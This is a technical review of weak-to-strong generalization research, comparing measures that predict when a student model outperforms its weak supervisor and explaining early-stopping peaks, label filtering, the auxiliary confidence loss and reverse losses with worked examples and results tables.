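Shin and colleagues also use the density to choose between sources of data. In each round, their algorithm picks the source with the highest estimated density plus a bonus for sources it has rarely sampled. The bonus keeps the algorithm from dropping a good source after one unrepresentative sample.

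To test this, the researchers split each language dataset into two sources, one with a density of 90% and the other with 10%, then ran 25 rounds. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, students trained on the selected data did better than students trained on random samples from both sources. The researchers say such improvements should not always be expected.

The test was easier than choosing between real sources. The researchers used the same detection method to create the two sources and to tell them apart, so the algorithm was almost certain to find the one with the higher detected density. Real sources would probably differ less in density and more in other ways, such as topic or the supervisor's accuracy.

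### Could model size explain the correlations?

Larger supervisors tend to have better features and to give more accurate labels. Any measure that falls as supervisors get larger will therefore tend to correlate with the student's error, even if it adds no information beyond size. Suppose the measure correlates with the student's error at 0.7, and size correlates with the measure at −0.8 and with the error at −0.85. After controlling for size, the correlation between the measure and the error is only about 0.06.

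Xue and colleagues checked whether size explains the correlation by looking only at the smaller supervisors in the Qwen experiment. On Cosmos QA, for example, they kept those with at most 8,000 activations. Among these, the number of activations had little relation to the student's error, but their measure was still strongly related to it. Size in this sense therefore can't explain the correlation there. In the molecule experiment, some small supervisors also produced better students than larger ones, probably because they were pretrained for longer, and the measure reflected this.

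The supervisor's accuracy is a harder baseline to beat, because the measure largely describes what the supervisor can't learn, and a supervisor that learns more will usually have a better student. Xue and colleagues compare their measure with size and dimension, which doesn't show whether it improves on predictions made from the supervisor's accuracy on a held-out set of correct labels. Such a control made a large difference to the correlation Goel and colleagues found between error similarity and improvement.

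Dong and colleagues control the dimensions directly in their simulations, but their five ResNets differ in both size and features. Shin and colleagues use the same two language models throughout, so model size can't explain why accuracy changes with the density.

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run are also all the same size. In their pretraining study, Yao and colleagues found that students based on Pythia and OLMo checkpoints did better when the checkpoint represented high-level concepts as linear directions in its activations. Model size can't explain this correlation, but the amount of pretraining might, because more pretraining improves many abilities at once.

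### How the measures compare

| | Feature measure (Xue and colleagues) | Intrinsic dimension and overlap (Dong and colleagues) | Overlap density (Shin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available before training? | Yes, from pretrained features and unlabelled inputs | Yes, from the same information | Before training the student, but after training the supervisor |
| Rank or size? | Rank of the student's error | Size of the gain, if label noise causes most errors | Direction in which accuracy changes |
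| Tests on language models | 50 supervisors and two students | Sentiment classification | One pair of models on 19 datasets |
| Every weight trained? | Yes, in one experiment | No direct test of the formula | No |
| Control for model size | Partial | In simulations only | Yes, the models stay the same |

Only Dong and colleagues' formula predicts how large the gain should be, and its close numerical agreement with the measured gain comes from simulated data. For fully fine-tuned language models, the best evidence is Xue and colleagues' ranking of supervisors. It could help a developer choose a supervisor for a given student, but it doesn't indicate whether that student will outperform the supervisor.

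The measures are also of limited use for comparing tasks. Xue and colleagues' bound depends on how much the correct labels vary, and the student's error also depends on its ceiling, so two tasks with the same value of the measure can have very different errors. Shin and colleagues set their thresholds separately for each dataset, so a density of 30% need not mean the same thing for two datasets.

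Evidence across model families is also incomplete. Xue and colleagues used supervisors from many families, but only one student in each experiment. To test whether their detected examples remain useful for another kind of model, Shin and colleagues identified them with a small neural network, then used them to train XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They saw a similar trend, but the test used simple classification datasets labelled by combining several weak sources, so it doesn't show whether examples chosen with one language model would help another.

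## Why do the gains often peak and then fall during training?

A student's accuracy on the true task often rises early in training, then falls as training on the weak labels continues. In theories that follow the student over time, this happens because the student learns the true task before its supervisor's mistakes. Theories that describe only the finished student can't explain the pattern.

### The curves in the original experiments

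Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy against the correct labels throughout training. In reward modelling, accuracy typically kept rising when student and supervisor were close in size. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training examples). The language tasks showed the same pattern.

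To measure the drop, the researchers picked the point in training where each student did best on correct test labels. PGR at that point was about 5 points higher than at the end of training in reward modelling, and about 15 points higher in the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours those that were high partly by chance.

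A developer without correct labels can't stop training this way. On the language tasks, the researchers also tried stopping when the student best matched weak labels held back from training. Stopping by correct labels was 10 points better, so stopping by weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

The gain doesn't depend on early stopping. Burns and colleagues trained for five epochs on chess and one on reward modelling without stopping early, and the students still usually outperformed their supervisors. Better stopping wouldn't close most of the gap in reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of it.

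Accuracy fell most when the gap between supervisor and student was large, even though larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. These findings are compatible because a larger student can fall from a higher peak and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a smaller one.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at predicting new labels from the same source. During the first epoch, however, the student sees each example only once. It can keep getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels on new inputs while it gets worse at the true task.

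Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Early in training, the student matches 90% of the supervisor's correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the supervisor on 75% of questions and is right on 81%. Later, it matches 95% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones, so its agreement rises to 87.5% but its accuracy falls to 75.5%.

A student from later in training would score higher on held-out weak labels, so these labels are a poor guide to when the gains peak. They still helped a little on the language tasks, perhaps because those students trained for two epochs and also overfit in the ordinary way.

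Within a single epoch, training for longer also means seeing more weak labels, so limiting the data can have a similar effect to stopping early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), supervisor and student are linear models with the same function class, and the student trains to convergence. Limiting the number of weak labels can produce a gain on its own. The gain appears at an intermediate number of labels, because the student misses much of the task when it has too few and can copy the supervisor's whole function when it has enough.

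The decline also depends on the errors having a pattern that carries over to new inputs. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) examines training in which a considerable share of the labels are unpredictable. Larger, deeper image networks did best after fitting all their training labels, and stopping early didn't visibly help. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving. Theories of shallow networks predict that fitting random noise eventually causes harm, so the result may not hold for every architecture.

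### Why an exact best fit has no peak

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, the theory of Xue and colleagues, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* all define the student as a best fit to the weak labels. This definition doesn't include training time, so each theory gives a single error for the student rather than a curve over training. When the best fit is a copy of the supervisor, the gain is zero, even if the student was much better earlier in training.

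Regularization offers a partial substitute for time. In the formula of Xue and colleagues, a student with regularization strength β reproduces a share λ/(λ + β) of a pattern along a feature direction of strength λ. A student that starts from zero and trains for time t reproduces a share

1 − e^(−λt)

Both shares are larger for strong directions than for weak ones, so weaker regularization acts much like longer training. The gains can therefore also peak as β varies. But the model at each β is the best fit to a different objective, and the comparison with longer training assumes fixed features.

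### A student that learns the truth first

Consider a linear student that starts at zero and trains in very small steps on unlimited weak labels. The true function has size 1 in one direction. The supervisor gets this part right but adds an error of 0.5 in a second direction. The student learns the first direction at rate 1 and the second at rate 0.1, so after time t

student's error = e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−0.1t))²

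The first term is the part of the truth that the student hasn't learned yet, and the second is the part of the supervisor's mistake that the student has copied.

| Time | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The student performs best at about time 2.7. After that, it has little left to learn about the truth and mostly learns to copy the teacher's mistake. The misfit falls throughout training, while the gain rises and then falls, so misfit measured partway through is a poor guide to the gain. This can happen even if the student never sees the same example twice.

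Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, prove that this can happen when the supervisor and student are both two-layer networks. Each has a fixed, random first layer, and training changes only the output layer. The supervisor has few hidden units and learns from unlimited correct labels, so its errors come entirely from its small size. The student has many more hidden units and learns different directions at different rates, as in the example.

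A narrow supervisor can't represent the truth exactly. Its best approximation spreads error over many directions, including ones the truth doesn't depend on. If the student learns those directions slowly, stopping early keeps it from learning most of the error. In one of the paper's constructions, the truth lies in a few directions of variance 1. If there were 1,000 other directions, each would have variance 0.01, and the student would learn the truth 100 times faster than the errors in those directions.

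For linear networks of this kind, Medvedev and colleagues prove that if the student stops training at the right time, its error is roughly proportional to the square of the supervisor's error, up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks, they prove that the student's error becomes negligible relative to the supervisor's as the supervisor gets wider. They simulated ReLU supervisors with 16 to 256 hidden units and students with 16,384. At the best stopping time, the student's error was about 1.18 times the supervisor's error to the power 1.85, so a supervisor error of 0.3 would give a student error of about 0.13. With much longer training, the students became copies of their supervisors.

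Oliveira and Paquette later showed that a ReLU student can also reach a quadratic improvement if all parts of the truth are equally complex. They assume that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, which they support with simulations but don't prove.

### How much can early stopping gain?

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit. If always answering zero gives an error of 1, then at every stopping time

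student's error ≥ ¾ × (supervisor's error)²

A slightly sharper version of the bound gives the following minimum errors:

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |

A supervisor that has barely learned the task therefore can't produce an accurate student in this setting. Even in a chain of students, each supervised by the one before, every student's error is still at least a quarter of the square of the first supervisor's error.

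The limit applies only to supervisors that would not improve if we scaled down their answers. The supervisor in the two-direction example does not meet this condition, because multiplying its answers by 0.8 reduces its error from 0.25 to 0.20. Its student can therefore reach an error of 0.02, which is below ¾ × 0.25², or about 0.05. The best student of the scaled-down supervisor has an error of about 0.06, which is above the limit of ¾ × 0.20², or 0.03. Early stopping can leave out a mistake that the supervisor added, but it can't restore the fifth of the truth that scaling removed from the labels.

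There may also be no good time to stop if the student learns some parts of the truth slowly. Suppose the truth in the example also has a part of size 0.3 in a third direction, which the supervisor gets right and the student learns at rate 0.1. By the time the student has learned this part, it has copied the supervisor's mistake, so the lowest error it can reach during training rises from 0.02 to about 0.07.

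Oliveira and Paquette prove a similar result for ReLU networks, which learn simple parts of a function before complex ones. In one case, the true function is mostly simple with a small complex part, and the supervisor can learn both. Either part alone would allow a quadratic improvement, but the two need different stopping times, and the best student's error is proportional to the supervisor's error to the power of only 5/3. In another case, the supervisor is too narrow to learn the complex part, and the student improves on the supervisor's error by at most a constant factor, whatever the stopping time.

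### When would a language model learn the mistakes first?

If we swap the two rates in the original example, the student learns the mistake ten times faster than the truth. Its error is 0.92 at time 1, 0.77 at time 3 and 0.39 at time 10, and it approaches the supervisor's error of 0.25 from above. The student is always worse than its supervisor, so early stopping can't produce a gain.

Early stopping can therefore help only if the model learns the true task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. In the kernel regime, the model learns each pattern in the labels at a roughly fixed speed, which is high if the pattern lies along a direction in which the output is highly sensitive to the weights. The true task would have to lie mainly along such directions, and the supervisor's mistakes along weaker ones. Pretraining could produce this arrangement if it develops strong features for the task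 but not for the quirks of a small model.

Burns and colleagues found direct evidence of this order when they tracked how often the student agreed with the supervisor's correct labels and with its wrong ones during training. With labels from a real weak model, the student often went through an early period of learning the task before it learned the supervisor's errors. This period was much shorter with the artificial errors on the longest prompts, probably because a model can easily detect prompt length.

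The two-direction example simplifies full fine-tuning. A pretrained model doesn't start from zero, and it may already share some of its supervisor's mistakes. With cross-entropy, how fast the model learns also depends on its current predictions. Outside the kernel regime, the features change too, so a mistake that the student learns slowly at first may become easier to learn later.

The favourable order can arise even when training creates the features. This happens in the convolutional model of *From Linear to Nonlinear* when data are abundant. At the right stopping time, the student in that model fits every correctly labelled training example, although its training loss is still large.

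### Levelling off or falling back

The theorem in the pretraining study by Yao and colleagues describes an improvement followed by a plateau, with no later decline.

But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the student could do better than the plateau for a while and then get worse without violating it. The paper's 2,000-step simulations did show such a decline, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the supervisor's systematic errors. They stopped after only 30 steps in a separate test of how pretraining affects the gain.

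Their curves for language models also level off, but they are plotted against the amount of pretraining, not fine-tuning time, so they don't show whether any student had passed its peak.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a separate reason to stop early. It proves that the student keeps its pretrained features for other tasks, but the proof relies on early stopping. Longer training could therefore harm the student's other abilities even if its accuracy on the supervised task were still rising.

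### Cleaning the weak labels

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to reduce the harm from wrong labels in larger, more recent models. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat to supervise DeepSeek 67B, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

The method has two stages:

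1. The supervisor answers each question ten times. If its most common answer appears often enough, the question and answer go into the training set.
2. The student trains on this set, then answers the discarded questions itself. Its most consistent answers join the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined data.

Neither stage uses correct labels. The table gives the PGR for ordinary training and after each stage.

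| Student | Test | Ordinary training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 7.2% | 98.6% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH | 36.2% | 112.8% | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 51.4% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 65.9% | 119.5% | 126.8% |

The PGR in the first row makes the improvement look larger than it is. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, and PGR rose so much because the ceiling was only about 5.6 points above the supervisor. A PGR above 100% means the student did better than the same model trained on the dataset's own solutions. One possible reason is that solutions written by a language model are better training material for another language model.

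The results show that cleaner labels helped, but not that accuracy peaked during training, because wrong labels could lower a student's final accuracy even if it never fell along the way. More recent experiments by Yao, Yang and colleagues give better evidence that long training does harm. Their GPT-2-XL student's accuracy fell below its supervisor's after extra epochs on 4,000 examples.

Filtering too strictly can also reduce accuracy. As Shi and colleagues raised the consistency threshold, accuracy first rose and then fell, even though the remaining labels became more accurate. The average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The second stage restored much of the original mix. But the final figures in the table are peaks over the thresholds that the researchers tried, and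 a developer without correct labels wouldn't know which threshold was best.

Burns and colleagues had less success with filtering. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Filtering may work better on mathematics problems because ten attempts at a problem can give many different wrong answers, so agreement among them is stronger evidence that an answer is right than confidence is on a yes-or-no question.

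They also added random noise to the weak labels, which made the students worse at imitating the supervisor, especially early in training, but didn't improve their final performance. Rewarding students for giving the same answer to rephrased inputs didn't help either, although the neighbourhood theory of Lang and colleagues suggests that such consistency should make mistakes harder to copy.

### Can a stopping rule work without correct labels?

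No stopping rule based only on the weak labels and the student's behaviour can work in every case. Suppose a developer sees that the supervisor's function has size 1 in the fast direction and 0.5 in the slow one. Training should stop at about time 2.7 if the slow part is a mistake, but it should continue if the slow part belongs to the truth, because the supervisor is then right. The developer observes the same things in both cases, as in Li and Cai's pair, so any stopping rule has to assume something about the truth.

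The formulas in the theories make such assumptions. Oliveira and Paquette's stopping time depends on the supervisor's true error and on how complex the truth is. Their results allow some imprecision. If the supervisor can learn every part of the truth, the student improves substantially when training stops anywhere between the point where it has learned the most complex part and the point where it reaches the complexity at which the supervisor's capacity runs out. A developer would then need only a rough idea of both limits, but no one has worked out how to estimate them for a language model.

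Researchers often train for a single epoch, as Yao and colleagues did to reduce overfitting in their pretraining study. But Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall within the first epoch. Because an epoch's length depends on the size of the dataset, a single epoch might end before the peak with 4,000 examples and long after it with a million.

A small set of correct labels could help locate the peak. With 500 yes-or-no questions and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1.9 points. If the ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, a 15-point difference in PGR is 3 points of accuracy. A difference that small would be hard to detect with two separate sets of 500 questions, but easier when every version of the student answers the same ones.

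Changing the training objective can also make the stopping time matter less. On language tasks with a large gap between the weak and strong models, Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop raised PGR by 15 points with ordinary training, but only about 5 points with the auxiliary confidence loss.

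## Why does the auxiliary confidence loss help?

Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks with the auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions. No theorem covers the method as they used it, and researchers have offered several explanations for why it works. Self-training, in which the student reinforces answers it reached early on, fits the evidence best. This explanation implies that the loss should do harm when those early answers are wrong.

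### How the loss works

Let w be the weak label, meaning the supervisor's probability of "yes", and let s be the student's current probability of "yes". The method first turns s into a hard answer h, which is 1 if s is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The student then minimises

loss = (1 − α) · CE(w, s) + α · CE(h, s)

Here CE(w, s) is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction when w is the target, and α is the weight on the student's own answer. Adding the two terms is the same as ordinary cross-entropy training with a mixed target:

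target = (1 − α)w + αh

Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student's prediction is 0.8, which hardens to 1. Ordinary training pulls the prediction down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the prediction hardly moves. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so training makes the student less confident, but its answer is still "yes".

When α is at least 0.5, a weak label can't reverse the student's hard answer on its own, because the mixed target never crosses 0.5. The answer can still change because training on other examples updates the same weights.

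The weak labels have more influence early in training because Burns and colleagues increased α linearly from zero to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. In the example, the target stays below 0.5 until α reaches about 0.29, which is 8% of the way through training for the largest students and 11% for the others. If the student still answers "yes" at that point, the loss starts to favor that answer.

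Burns and colleagues reset the threshold t for every batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the examples harden to "yes". This matches the balanced answers in their datasets.

### Results on the GPT-4 family

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole performance gap. The researchers tuned their settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, without tuning the method to GPT-4.

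Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also had little effect or made results worse on some datasets, such as those where larger models were less accurate even after training on correct labels. The largest students had a higher weight α as well as more pretraining, so the comparison across sizes doesn't separate the effect of the student's abilities from that of the weight.

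The auxiliary confidence loss reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's. On a yes-or-no task, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The loss also made it matter less when training stopped, as the earlier comparison of stopping rules showed.

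### Replications on open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment in *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). A Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights supervised a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, and α was 0.5. The researchers trained the student with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. They scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example.

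The student did better with the confidence loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in a t-test and 0.079 in a rank-based test). A test that only counts how many datasets improved or got worse would give p of about 0.013. The results differ because the drops on the other five datasets were larger than a typical gain. EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in the range of sizes where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect, so the result doesn't contradict theirs.

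Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a larger student, Qwen-14B, and based their code on OpenAI's. (They are a different group from Lang and colleagues, who developed the neighbourhood theory.) The table gives test accuracy with two supervisors, GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. The last column shows results for students trained with the reversed misfit, KL(S, W), instead of cross-entropy.

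| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |

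The confidence loss improved accuracy in four of the six cases and made almost no difference in one. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and left the student below its supervisor. With the better supervisor, it raised the same student's BoolQ accuracy by 1.7 points. A large gap between supervisor and student is therefore not enough for the loss to help.

### Does the loss help by increasing the misfit?

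The misfit theorem ties the gain to the misfit, but only for the student that fits the weak labels best. The confidence loss increases disagreement with those labels by deliberately moving the student away from the best fit, so the theorem doesn't imply that the loss helps by increasing the misfit.

Suppose the true answer to every question is 0, the supervisor always answers 1, and the student can choose any constant. The student that best fits the supervisor also answers 1, so it has no misfit and no gain. Pushing the student to either 0 or 2 gives a misfit of 1, but at 0 the student is perfect, while at 2 its squared error is 4, compared with the supervisor's 1. Whether the student improves depends on the direction of the push, which the theorem doesn't determine once the student is no longer the best fit.

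A larger misfit isn't enough to improve the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, another way of making the student fit them less closely, and final accuracy didn't improve. The BoolQ student fell below its supervisor, so its disagreements with the weak labels must have introduced more errors than they corrected. We can therefore use misfit to describe what the loss did in the successful cases, but not to predict which cases will succeed.

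### Does it help to make the student more confident?

Burns and colleagues note that their method is closely related to entropy minimisation, a technique for learning from unlabelled data. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so penalising entropy pushes every prediction towards a definite answer.

Xu and colleagues give this idea some theoretical support. Their analysis of cross-entropy suggests that a student with more certain predictions is more likely to surpass its supervisor. Their bound on the gain contains the misfit KL(S, W), which tends to grow as the student becomes more confident. With a weak label of 0.6, for example, the misfit is about 0.02 if the student's prediction is 0.7 and about 0.23 if it is 0.9.

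But the student answers "yes" at both 0.7 and 0.9, so its accuracy is the same. Greater confidence also tends to move the student away from the average supervisor M, which increases the error term ε in the same bound. The argument is about test loss, but the results that need explaining are about accuracy. To change accuracy, the extra confidence would have to affect what the student learns during training.

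The confidence loss also differs from an entropy penalty in that it pushes hardest on nearly undecided predictions, where the penalty does almost nothing. We can measure the push by the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score before the sigmoid, leaving out the weight α. At a prediction of 0.8, the hardened term pushes towards "yes" with a strength of 0.20 and the entropy penalty with 0.22. At 0.55, the strengths are 0.45 and 0.05.

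EleutherAI tested the entropy version by leaving the student's own prediction soft in the mixed target. It wasn't convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy. Of the modifications tested, only the hardened version showed signs of a consistent benefit. That benefit was weak, so the comparison can't rule out entropy minimisation as part of why the loss helps much larger models.

If confidence were the main cause, the loss should fail when the student is confidently wrong and add little when the student is already certain of most answers. Burns and colleagues don't compare the benefit with how confident each student was beforehand, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

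### How much does the balanced threshold matter?

Setting the threshold so that half of each batch hardens to "yes" gives the student information about the share of correct answers that are "yes", which ordinary training doesn't use directly. It also helps if the student leans towards "yes" on every example. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would then harden every prediction to "yes" and reinforce the bias, but the balanced threshold hardens the lower-scoring half of the batch to "no".

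Burns and colleagues report in their appendix that this balancing mechanism had a small or neutral effect for most model pairs and datasets, and a significant benefit in a few cases. The prior on the answers therefore can't explain most of the rise from 25% to nearly 80%.

The balancing can also introduce mistakes. Even when a dataset is perfectly balanced, the number of "yes" answers in a random batch of 32 examples differs from 16 by about two on average. The threshold would then harden about two of a perfect student's correct predictions to the wrong answer. If 70% of the true answers were "yes" and the threshold still split each batch in half, 20% of that student's hardened answers would be wrong.

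When the classes are unbalanced, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating each class's share of the examples from the weak model's predictions. That estimate could inherit the weak model's bias, for instance if the model answers "yes" too often. They also say the mechanism is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it can't easily extend to chess moves or written text.

Small batches make the threshold unreliable too. EleutherAI processed one example at a time and used the median of the last 32 predictions instead. *Revisiting*, described below, lowered α to 0.2 because its batches were small.

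### Are reverse losses doing the same thing?

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy CE(w, s), in which the weak label is the target. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two, so the loss is

−[s log w + (1 − s) log(1 − w)]

If w is 0.5, this loss is the same whatever the student predicts, so a supervisor that gives both answers equal probability has no influence. Researchers call reverse losses "mode-seeking" because they favour concentrating probability on one likely answer over spreading it across several.

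*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) argues for reverse losses and proves a version of the misfit theorem for reverse KL, though the theorem still requires a convex function class containing the truth. Reverse KL training minimises the same KL(S, W) that appears in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem, so it avoids the mismatch between that theorem and ordinary training.

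A single example shows how reverse cross-entropy differs from the confidence loss. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the student gives it a probability of 0.8, and the supervisor either leans towards "no" or is undecided. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the student towards "no", measured as before. For the confidence loss, α is 0.5 and the student's prediction hardens to "yes".

| Weak label | Ordinary cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss |
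|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The two methods are similar when the supervisor is unsure, but reverse cross-entropy gives much less protection against confident mistakes. If the student can fit every label, reverse cross-entropy eventually pushes each prediction all the way to the supervisor's more likely answer, so the student copies all of the supervisor's hard answers. Reverse KL instead has its minimum on each example at s = w, as ordinary KL does, so the direction of the KL affects the result only if the student can't match the labels or training stops before it does.

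Reverse losses should therefore help when the supervisor is mostly uncertain about the labels it gets wrong, and fail when it is confident about them. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* acknowledges that the reverse losses can do worse when the labels are extremely noisy. In its reward-modelling experiments, which used GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, the reverse losses did better overall.

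Adding the confidence loss in the same experiments gave a slight improvement. We would expect a small effect at α = 0.2. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student that answers "yes", the mixed target is 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the weak label can still reverse the answer. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy plus the confidence term did consistently better than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy plus the same term. This suggests that reverse cross-entropy and the confidence loss work in different ways, since otherwise combining them should have added little.

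In the experiments of Lang, Huang and Li, the benefits of the confidence loss and reverse KL also appeared on different tasks. With the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss added 4.3 points on SciQ, while reverse KL added only 0.6. On BoolQ with the same supervisor, the confidence loss lowered performance and reverse KL helped slightly. Reverse KL improved on ordinary training in all six cases, though by at most 2.1 points. It seems safer, but its results don't explain why the confidence loss helps.

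Xu and colleagues likewise find that reverse cross-entropy is less sensitive to an uncertain supervisor, and report that combining it with ordinary cross-entropy consistently improved their student models.

### Does the student teach itself?

In self-training, a model uses its own predictions as labels for further training. Burns and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Wei and colleagues as evidence that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. That analysis relies on an expansion condition like the one in the neighbourhood theory.

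Suppose a student at first gives five similar questions the same answer. The correct answer to all five is "yes", and the supervisor's labels are 0.8 for four of them and 0.2 for the fifth. The student's best common prediction is 0.68. With ordinary training, it may later learn to distinguish the fifth question and lower its prediction there to 0.2. With the confidence loss at α = 0.5, the target for the fifth question is 0.6, so a student that fits the target still answers "yes".

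If the supervisor instead gives 0.2 to four questions and 0.8 to the fifth, the same process does harm. The student starts with "no" for the whole group, and the target for the one correctly labelled question is 0.4. That target still favours "no", so the only correct label in the group doesn't correct the student's mistake. If this explanation is right, the loss should fail wherever the supervisor is wrong about most of a group of similar inputs, or the student learns the mistakes before the task.

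The example assumes that the student treats similar questions alike, but the confidence loss doesn't enforce this. Wei and colleagues' theory uses an explicit penalty on inconsistent answers, so it doesn't directly apply to the confidence loss. Pretraining may provide enough consistency by itself, but nobody has shown that it does.

The pattern across model sizes fits the self-training account. Burns and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on seven tasks without fine-tuning, using prompts with either no examples or five. Most models did poorly, but accuracy rose sharply for the largest, so their own answers were more worth reinforcing. These are also the models that the confidence loss helped most. Students trained with the loss generally did better than the same models prompted with five weakly labelled examples, so the loss does more than recover what a prompt would reveal.

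This explanation also fits the test in which the prompt included the supervisor's label. The student could learn to copy the label almost immediately, before the loss had any correct answers to preserve, which would explain why the loss recovered so little of the performance gap in that test.

The BoolQ result has a similar explanation. With GPT-2's labels, ordinary training left the student only one point above its supervisor, which suggests that the student had not learned the intended task, and reinforcing its answers made it worse. With better labels, the student did better without the auxiliary loss, and adding the loss helped. If this explanation is right, the loss should help when the student is more accurate than the weak labels at the end of the warm-up, and do little or do harm when it isn't. Checking this would require the student's accuracy at that point.

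#### When the student's answers deserve trust

Lang, Huang and Li also tested a method that decides for each question whether to use the student's own answer. They trained the student to predict whether it knew the answer, using correct labels from a different dataset. The estimated probability that it knew was 99.6% for a science question about the disease that occurs when cell division is no longer regulated, where the proposed answer was "cancer". It was 13.4% for a question about what forms if nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain, where the proposed answer was "acid snow".

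When this probability was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This method was the most accurate in all six cases. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it reached 68.6%, compared with 62.2% for the confidence loss. The results support the idea that a student's own answers help when they are likely to be right. They also show a weakness of the confidence loss, which gives every hardened answer the same weight. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the method needs correct labels from another task.

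An adaptive version of the confidence loss, which Guo and colleagues developed for image models in 2024, did worse than ordinary training in four of the six cases.

#### Evidence against simple self-training

EleutherAI tried a more direct form of self-training. They trained a student on weak labels, used it to relabel its own training set, and then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels. They did this twice and saw no consistent improvement. They also tried skipping examples on which the student was already confident, which should protect its answers much as the confidence loss does, but this wasn't convincingly better than ordinary training.

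These results weaken the self-training account, but the relabelling experiment uses answers from a fully trained student, which may already have copied many mistakes. The confidence loss starts reinforcing the student's answers early in training. The models were also small enough that the confidence loss itself had little effect.

#### Tasks the student wouldn't do by itself

Reinforcing the student's own answers can interfere with what it learns from the supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues couldn't change the training loss of GPT-4o-mini, so they imitated the confidence loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak supervisor and one from the strong model. The student was more accurate than when trained on the weak answers alone, but it picked up less of the supervisor's style.

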